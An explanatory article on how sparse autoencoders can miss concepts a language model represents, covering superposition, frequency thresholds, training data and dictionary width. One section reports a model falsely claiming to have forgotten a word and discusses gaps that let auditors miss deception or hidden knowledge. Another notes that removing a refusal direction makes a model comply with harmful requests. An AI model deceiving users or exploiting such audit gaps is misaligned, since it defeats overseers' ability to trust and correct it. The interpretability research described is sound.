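# Missing concepts in sparse autoencoders and how to tell whether the language model lacks them

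## Sparse autoencoders and what a missing concept can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a trained language model to break that activity down into recognisable parts, called latents. Ideally, each latent responds to a single concept, meaning any property a person can name, such as "is about Camden" or "is a harmful request". An SAE's latents make up its dictionary, which researchers read as a rough list of what the model represents. The list has gaps, which can arise in two ways that look the same in the dictionary. In a discovery failure, the model represents the concept, but the SAE or the search through its latents does not show it. In a representational absence, the model does not represent the concept at the place the SAE examines.

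### The London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. When asked, the model could list all of the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many areas. But in the largest SAE, which had about 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

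To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents that were most active on the last token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text.) Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the explanation singled out the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would have failed, but changing "such as" to "especially" would have been just enough for it to pass.

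Templeton and colleagues took the missing boroughs as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found, and they suggested that larger SAEs might extract them. (A feature here is a variable that the language model itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it.) Coverage rose with the number of latents across their three SAEs, which supports this reading. But the 60% figure measures the whole procedure, including the search for latents. An accurate Camden latent would count as missing if it ranked sixth in the search, or if its written explanation was "places in north London". A borough might also not need its own latent. The paper's example is New York City, which two latents could identify together if one stood for "large non-capital city" and the other for "in New York state".

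Claude 3 Sonnet could list the boroughs, but this doesn't show at which layer, or on which token, it has a variable for each one. The SAE covered only one layer, and the search was limited to one token. The missing 40% could therefore include quite different cases, and telling them apart requires some background on what an SAE works with.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The layers add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues took their activations from this stream about halfway through the model.

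Trying to interpret a network by finding what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and two hypotheses explain how a network can work with them.

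The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the strength of the concept corresponds to how far the activation extends along that direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{j} \rho_j \, \mathbf{w}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\rho_j$ is the value of property $j$ on the current input (how strongly the text is in French, say), and $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction for that property. The hypothesis comes in two strengths. On the weak version some concepts have such directions; on the strong version all of them do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a broad review of the field, counts the success of several linear methods as support for the weak version and cites work that shows the strong version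 to be false for some models. An SAE needs the hypothesis to hold for whichever concept one is looking for, and the weak version gives no assurance of that.

In superposition, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature has to overlap with others, and reading one feature then picks up some interference from its neighbours. This works because most features are inactive most of the time. Shi and colleagues give a small example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with value $t$, measuring the activation along its direction gives $t$, and measuring along either of the other two gives $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and so recovers all three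 feature values exactly from two dimensions. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel out and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

A still smaller example matters for the question of absence. Take two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and store both in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The readings $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recover both features except when both are active at once, which happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that they recover is

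$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

about 0.99 when each feature is active 1% of the time. The best purely linear reading recovers exactly half of the variance, however small $p$ is. Anyone who tested for $f_1$ with a linear method alone would get a mediocre score for a feature that the network stores almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues draw the moral that a low score from a linear probe (a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations) need not imply that a feature is absent.

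### How an SAE builds its dictionary

If activations are sums of a few active directions out of a very large stock, then one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone, without labels. The SAE does this with two layers. The encoder computes a value for each latent,

$$a_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per latent,

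$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $F$ is the width of the dictionary and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise the following loss, averaged over the training activations:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda \, \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i(\mathbf{x}) \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert}_{\text{sparsity}} .$$

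The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The second term, in the form Templeton and colleagues used, grows with the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by making every $a_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ huge.

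The reconstruction and sparsity terms are both necessary. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an autoencoder with so many more latents than dimensions could reconstruct everything without the sparsity term by assigning one latent to each axis of the activation space and leaving the rest unused. The resulting dictionary would be useless for interpretation. But if the sparsity penalty is too heavy, the SAE drops information that the activation contained.

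Besides silencing latents that should be inactive, the penalty on total activity lowers the values of those that should be active, a side effect called shrinkage. This is part of the reason several variants of the sparse autoencoder are in use.

- A ReLU SAE with the penalty above is the original design.
- A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any value below the threshold to zero.

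The newer designs now dominate the public releases. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection and TopK SAEs for the Qwen and Llama models. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that every SAE design rests on an assumption about how a model encodes concepts, and that this assumption affects which concepts the SAE can detect. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that each latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE responds on one side of a flat boundary through the activation space, so these designs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest.

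The SAEs in the boroughs study had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (this average is an SAE's L0), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to about 35% of the variance was therefore left in the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which can't be studied by inspecting latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so its working dictionary had about 12 million entries rather than 34 million.

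The loss measures only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, so a concept gets its own latent only if that latent lowers their total over the training data. Whether it does depends on how often the concept occurs and how much it changes the activation. A concept could be important to the model's behaviour and still change the activation very little. Templeton and colleagues call their objective a proxy for interpretability and say they do not know how to tell whether the balance between reconstruction error and penalty is right.

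### An explanation fitted after the fact

An SAE is trained after the language model is finished, and nothing it learns changes the model's weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, see this as the root problem. They argue that ordinary training optimises a model for prediction without requiring its variables to match human concepts, and that an SAE trained afterwards produces descriptions with no structural relationship to the pathway behind the model's predictions. Their group, Guide Labs, builds models with named concepts inside them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the SAE's loss function supports their argument, because it scores two dictionaries equally if they reconstruct the activations equally well with the same sparsity penalty, even if one is closer to the model's own variables.

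Different training runs produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. With 131,000 latents on one component of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two runs shared only 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations but should not be treated as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. A latent for a concept may therefore be missing from one run and appear in another, even though the model is the same.

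The unshared 70% contains reproducible structure rather than just noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one reappears in an independent run. Latents that reappear carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Those that don't reliably reappear have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text. As groups, however, they reflect regions of the activation space that are the same from run to run, and each SAE divides such a region differently. So a concept in one of these regions could have its own latent in one dictionary and be spread over several in another.

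Good scores on the usual quality measures do not show that a dictionary is complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose decoder directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values. These versions scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction fidelity, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well a few latents predict a known property. If random directions can score 0.87 for interpretability, a high score cannot be strong evidence that the latents match the model's features, let alone cover them all.

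There is no agreed mathematical criterion for whether a set of latents captures the units the model works with. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* calls this a matter of subjective human judgement. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) asks how anyone would know that a learned dictionary holds the true atoms, and tries to derive predictions that experiments could check. The number of latents doesn't settle the question, since the researcher chooses it. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the makers of the first Gemma Scope collection that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

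### Six cases that look alike

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that researchers looking for a small set of latents for a useful concept usually don't find one, and that the cause is unclear. It suggests that the model may not divide up the subject as the researcher does, in which case the SAE is working as intended, or that the SAE's training data may have been too narrow or its dictionary too small. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, adds two more possible causes, the constraints built into the dictionary and the procedure that computes the latents' values. Neither paper says much about the search for the latent, though the boroughs study shows how much can go wrong there. Including a failed search, there are six possible explanations for a missing concept.

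If the concept is **absent from the model**, no layer has a variable for it. The model may still handle the topic competently using other variables.

A concept can be **held elsewhere** in the model, at a layer or token position the SAE does not cover. Refusal of harmful requests is probably an example. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for latents connected with refusal and cites evidence that safety-related directions may already be present at earlier layers and on the last token of the user's message. It leaves those locations for later work. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that models spread some features across several layers. An SAE on the residual stream can pick up what earlier layers have contributed, since the stream is the sum of their outputs, but it misses what later layers add to a feature.

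**Never learned.** The activation contains the concept, but the SAE did not learn a latent for it. The suspected cause is usually rarity, because a concept that seldom occurs in the SAE's training data has little effect on the loss.

The concept may be **shared among latents**, so that several represent it together and none represents it alone. For example, the dictionary might represent New York City as the overlap of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Another form is splitting, where several narrow latents each cover part of a broad concept and none covers the whole.

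A concept may have a latent that is **unreliable**, meaning that it fires on many of the right examples but not on others that seem just as clear. One known cause is absorption, where a more specialised latent fires instead of the general one on some examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from both splitting and absorption that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

**Overlooked or mislabelled.** The autoencoder has a good latent for the concept, but the researcher didn't recognise it. A language model usually generates the labels from examples of each latent's activity, and Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that these labels are hypotheses that need testing on fresh examples and near misses.

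The cases differ in what they predict for tests that go beyond reading the list of latents.

| Case | What further tests should show |
|---|---|
| Absent from the model | Probes fail at every layer and token; wider dictionaries and the reconstruction error yield nothing |
| Held elsewhere | Probes fail at the site examined and succeed at another; an SAE trained there may find a latent |
| Never learned | A probe succeeds on the activations and does worse on the latents; the error carries the missing information; a wider or better-targeted SAE may find a latent |
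| Shared among latents | No single latent predicts the concept well; a combination of latents does |
| Unreliable | One latent is usually right when it fires but misses many examples; a probe on the activations catches those |
| Overlooked or mislabelled | Ranking all latents by how well they separate labelled examples turns up a good one |

Real results will be less clear-cut than these predictions because cases can combine. A latent can be both unreliable and badly labelled, or a concept can be partly in the latents and partly in the error. The first row is also much harder to establish than the others. A successful test at one site is enough to show that a concept is present, but showing that it is absent requires tests to fail at every site, using methods that would have detected the concept if it were there. The example of two features stored in one number shows that a linear probe can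 miss a concept that is present.

People who disagree about whether a model "has" a concept may both be right if they are making claims at different levels. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. At the lowest, some method can predict the concept from the activation better than chance. Near the top, changing the feature changes the model's behaviour by the expected route. A concept can meet the lowest level but not the highest, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

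### Two ways to misread a gap

One error is to infer from a missing SAE latent that the model does not represent the concept. This assumes that the SAE learned a latent for everything in the activations and that the search would have found it. The boroughs study gives good reason to doubt both assumptions, and the seed experiments alone undermine the first. If the inference were valid, retraining the SAE would change which concepts the model represents.

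The opposite error is to attribute every gap to the autoencoder. A model's good performance on a task doesn't show that it has a particular concept, because it may use a different one. For example, researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, on the moves of Othello games, and others then looked inside it for a representation of the board. According to Templeton and colleagues, researchers first assumed that the model's features would be of the form "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here". Instead, the model represented squares by whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. An SAE with no latent for "black has a piece here" would have accurately reflected the model, and training a larger SAE to find one would have been a waste.

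Another drawback of blaming the autoencoder is that nothing can refute this explanation, because a larger SAE that nobody has trained could always contain the missing latent. Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries are quite likely orders of magnitude short of complete. They have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and they expect that extracting them all with their methods would take far more compute than training the model did.

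These errors matter when people use SAEs to check a model for deception. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, secrecy and power-seeking, and tested detection in one small case. They told the model to "forget" a word, which its architecture does not allow, and the model falsely replied that it had. Just before its answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers forced that latent to twice its maximum value, the model gave the word and replied that it could not forget it. Forcing a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

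The experiment worked because the researchers looked at whatever was active. They say they might not have predicted the internal-conflict latent. An auditor who checked only for a latent labelled "deception" and found it inactive could have judged the same answer honest. The dictionary's training data had a similar gap. It included no conversations in the format users use with the model, although the model gave its false answer in such a conversation.

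An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and never accept a failure to find a deception latent as evidence of honesty. The check then cannot clear any model, however honest, and the auditor will be tempted to keep trying methods until one finds something that correlates with lying. Even a real deception latent proves little on its own. Any model trained on enough novels will represent deceit, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

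Gaps in a dictionary are even harder to detect when they involve knowledge that the model does not reveal. The gap in the London boroughs came to light because Claude 3 Sonnet would list them when asked, which gave the researchers an independent reason to think that the dictionary was incomplete. An auditor has no such evidence when a model holds information but does not reveal it. Whether the knowledge is absent or the SAE has missed it, the auditor sees a model that does not mention the fact and a dictionary that has no latent for it.

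## Rare concepts, dictionary size and training data

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and its loss is an average over all the training activations. A latent that helps on one token in a thousand therefore lowers the loss far more than one that helps as much on one token in a million.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work this out for a simplified case. Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of the activations, always with size 1, and that all the features have perpendicular directions. If the feature has no latent, each occurrence adds 1 to the reconstruction error. If it has one, the SAE can rebuild it exactly but pays the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Giving the feature a latent therefore lowers the average loss by

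$$p_i \,(1 - \lambda).$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every feature, only frequency affects the ranking, so the best dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a feature present in one activation in a thousand lowers the average loss by 0.0009, and a latent for a feature present in one in a million lowers it by a thousandth of that.

Real features also differ in size. By the same reasoning, giving a latent to a feature of size $m$ lowers the loss by $p_i(m^2 - \lambda m)$, so the dictionary can leave out a feature that barely changes the activation and include a rarer but stronger one. Michaud and colleagues also worry that a common feature whose values lie on a curve could use up many latents that would otherwise go to rarer features.

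Their model also explains why a flattening loss curve isn't evidence that a dictionary is nearly complete. If feature frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from uncovered features shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of latents. Each new latent then reduces the loss by less than the one before, even if millions of features still have no latent.

### The frequency threshold

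Templeton and colleagues measured how closely coverage follows frequency in their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and 100 to 200 concepts in each, favouring single-word names with few other common meanings. For each concept, they checked whether the dictionary had a latent for it and counted how often its name occurred in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. They counted by searching the text for the name with a space on each side, so the count for the element lead, for example, included uses of the verb.

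Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it mentions rarely or never did not. The cut-off was similar in all four categories and fell as the dictionary grew. In each SAE, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that are not dead. The shares of dead latents that Templeton and colleagues report give these approximate values:

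| Latents in the SAE | Dead | Live | One over live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When the researchers adjusted for the number of live latents, the three coverage curves nearly coincided. They speculate that this comes from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If latents represent the most common concepts first, as in the model of Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with $N$ live latents would then cover concepts down to a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

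The largest SAE has about 12 million live latents, so a concept must occur about once in 12 million tokens, or 83 times per billion, to have a 50% chance of getting its own latent. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens is 83 times too rare. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a latent specific to such a concept would take on the order of a billion live latents. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of occurrences, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute scales with the product of the two, so it would rise by a factor of about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000.

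The chance that a concept has a latent rises gradually with the concept's frequency, and the threshold marks the middle of that rise. Some concepts above it have no latent, and some below it do. A researcher can therefore use frequency to judge how surprising a missing latent is, but not to determine whether a given concept will be in the dictionary.

The coverage study also doesn't show why the rare concepts are missing. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to the one Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from, so an element that is rare in one is rare in the other. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the SAE's training data or the one in the model's. The SAE may have had too few examples of the element to learn a latent for it, or the model may have had too few to form a strong feature, or both. The model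 can list the London boroughs, which is at least some evidence that it knows them, but the coverage study includes no such check for each element or animal.

### One model, two sets of training data

Keeping the language model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text can separate the two explanations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. They trained two SAEs with identical settings on its residual stream about halfway through the network. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text and documents, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a million chatbot conversations. They put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so the format alone could not explain a difference between the SAEs.

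As a target they used the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had described earlier. Finding it takes no SAE. One runs the model on harmful and harmless instructions, records the activation on the last token of each prompt, and subtracts the averages:

$$\mathbf{r} = \overline{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}} .$$

Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions. Removing this direction from the model's activations makes the model comply with requests that it would otherwise refuse, so there is good evidence that the model both has the direction and uses it. The question is then whether each SAE can rebuild it from a few latents. Passing the same activations through an SAE gives the reconstructed direction

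$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \left( \bar{a}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{i,\text{harmless}} \right) \mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average value of latent $i$ on each set of prompts. The constant offset in the decoder cancels out. A latent matters to the reconstruction if its average differs a lot between harmful and harmless prompts.

The chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the web-text SAE, and with far fewer latents. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by the size of these differences, took the top $k$, and fitted new weights to approximate the true refusal direction as closely as possible. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the direction better than the chat SAE did with one.

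In the chat SAE, the two latents with the largest positive differences were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-text SAE's top two seemed to have little to do with refusal. One was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent whose direction best matched refusal was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" anywhere in the prompt. It apparently represents references to harm in general, a broader concept than a harmful request.

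Kissane and colleagues then tested both best-matching latents. They removed each latent's direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented refusals more effectively than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

The model was the same throughout, and the SAEs had the same size and amount of training data, so the gap in the web-text dictionary is a discovery failure. The gap was hard to see in the usual quality scores, since the web-text SAE still explained 75% of the variance of activations on chat text, against 81% for the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues attribute the gap to rarity. They reason that text about harmful things is common on the web but instructions to do harmful things are much rarer, so a latent for such instructions would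 be a poor use of one of the 32,768 places in the dictionary. They offer this as an intuition and did not count how often the instructions occur in the Pile.

To compare the effect of the data with that of the model, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the model before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, and it had a latent closer to that direction. For this direction, the choice of training text mattered more than whether the SAE was trained on the base or chat model. One possible reason is that a contrast between harmful and harmless instructions captures recognition of a harmful request as well as the decision to refuse it, and a base model could have the first without the second.

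The experiment used one small model and trained one standard ReLU SAE for each combination of model and dataset. Dictionaries change with the random seed, so some of the difference between two SAEs could be due to chance, and the researchers say that a more rigorous study would vary the seed and the sparsity penalty. They also did not test whether a much wider web-text SAE would have found the missing latent. Some evidence suggests that the result is not specific to Qwen. The project began when one of the researchers noticed that a Gemma Scope SAE, trained on general text, needed many latents to express the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B. Kissane and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which adding text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data produced more latents about them.

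Better data may not be enough for practical use, however. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. No single SAE latent could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, even in the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data helped, but the team's overall verdict on them remained negative.

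### What wider dictionaries add

Instead of changing the text, one can add latents. A wider SAE nearly always has latents that a narrower one lacks, but many could be finer versions of what was already there. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for instance, Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE had become eleven narrower ones in the largest, which mostly subdivide a concept the smallest SAE already had. They also found a group of latents for earthquakes in the two larger SAEs and nothing similar nearby in the smallest, so these latents add a concept that was missing.

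In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask copy a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it carries information that the smaller SAE was missing. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and adding the latent duplicates it.

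Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they use a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is at most 0.7. They compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and checked the shortcut by adding the larger SAE's latents one at a time:

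| Similarity to closest latent in the smaller SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

The shortcut is good at picking out latents that add information, but it misses some, since almost a third of the latents above the threshold also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary.

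One of the novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, was active on words like "suggest" and "note". On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error was 0.59 above its usual level, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. GPT-2's activations contained the information, but the smaller SAE had failed to capture it.

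Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, repeated the exercise with SAEs of up to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and with two Gemma Scope SAEs. They conclude from the novel latents that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. But widening a dictionary fills gaps inefficiently, because much of the extra capacity goes to reconstruction latents, which made up 879 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents in the comparison above. Gaps also remained at the largest size. In Bussmann and Leask's SAEs, a dictionary 128 times as wide as the narrowest still had 42% of the narrowest one's mean squared error. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will ever produce a single complete list, and they advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task.

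A wider dictionary can also appear to recover a missing concept by chance. With more latents to choose from, the best match for any concept tends to improve, even if the latents are meaningless. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows that, for SAEs on image models, match scores rise with dictionary size even if the SAE is untrained. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score corrects for this. For one SAE design on a set of bird photographs, the corrected score peaked at 512 latents and then fell. Purple underparts are very rare in these photographs, and none of the four images retrieved through the best-matching latent for that concept showed them.

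### Dictionaries for a single subject

If a concept is rare in general text but common in a specialized field, training the SAE on text from that field raises the concept's frequency without adding latents. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs trained on general text. Their example latents include ones for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear. The Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison on medical text include ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

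The evidence from O'Neill and colleagues doesn't establish their further conclusion that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its subject requires. Explained variance mostly reflects what is common or large in medical text, and a list of good latents doesn't show which ones are missing. A medical SAE could still miss a rare disease, just as a general SAE misses mononucleosis.

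A cheaper approach keeps the general SAE and adds to it. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, freeze an existing SAE and train a small second one to predict what the first leaves out, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, on text from one field. Adding the two outputs gives the improved reconstruction. The second SAE has only 1,024 latents, of which about five are active on a token. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose original SAE had learned from English educational web pages, were as follows:

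| Text | Variance explained before | Variance explained after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 77% |

The score on general text stayed at about 72%. The jump for Russian shows how much a dictionary trained on English can miss in a model that handles both languages. Most of the gain seems to come from the new text rather than from the two-stage design. Koriagin and colleagues got the same 77%, with slightly more latents active, when they instead added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the original SAE and trained only those on the United Nations debates. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised the score on them to 85% but cut the score on general text to 52%, so a dictionary can lose old concepts while learning new ones.

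Koriagin and colleagues had ready-made collections of text for each field. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) shows how to build such a collection from a small sample. Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, used a search model to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web collection, and continued training an existing SAE on the result. This SAE covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than one given the same extra training on the whole web collection. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent's direction most strongly promotes in the model's output. This measure is indirect because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

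They also tried changing the loss itself. In place of the average loss over a batch of $N$ examples, they minimise

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i} \right),$$

where $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one example, containing a rare concept, has a loss of 3. The average is 1.02, so the rare example hardly counts. With $t = 5$ the result is about 2.08, and nearly all the pressure to improve comes from the rare example. Muhamed and colleagues report that this version detects more rare concepts, at some cost in how precisely its latents can control the model.

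All these methods require someone to choose a subject first. Training on chemistry text helps a researcher who suspects that a chemical concept is missing, but not one who is looking for knowledge that nobody thought to ask about.

One way around this is to train the SAE on text generated by the language model itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had models generate about 100 million tokens each from only a start marker, and trained SAEs on that text. They were concerned with the opposite of a missing concept, that an SAE trained on text unlike the model's own training data could learn latents that reflect the text and not the model. In a test of how well SAE outputs support text classification, these SAEs beat those trained on web text in 12 of 18 cases. They also had fewer latents active on random strings of tokens in five of seven models.

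The evidence on consistency is less favourable to training on the model's own text. Two SAEs with different seeds agreed more when trained on this text than on instruction datasets. But in all five models tested, they agreed even more when trained on web text from the Pile. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared portion was about 9% with the model's own text and 11% with the Pile.

When an SAE is trained on text that the model generated itself, concepts the model seldom writes about are also rare in the training data. Information that the model holds but does not reveal might never appear there. Cho and colleagues did not test chat or instruction-tuned models, where this problem matters most.

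### Diminishing returns from more data

Another option is to train the SAE on more of the same text, though this seems to help little on some measures. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference SAE's. Performance was also only slightly worse in a test that uses a single latent to predict a known concept, and in some settings the SAEs trained on fewer tokens did better.

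The latents themselves stabilized much more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE. They counted the two as the same only if the latent's encoder and decoder weights both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of the latents passed with 5 million tokens, 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For a standard ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Two dictionaries can therefore perform almost equally well while containing largely different latents.

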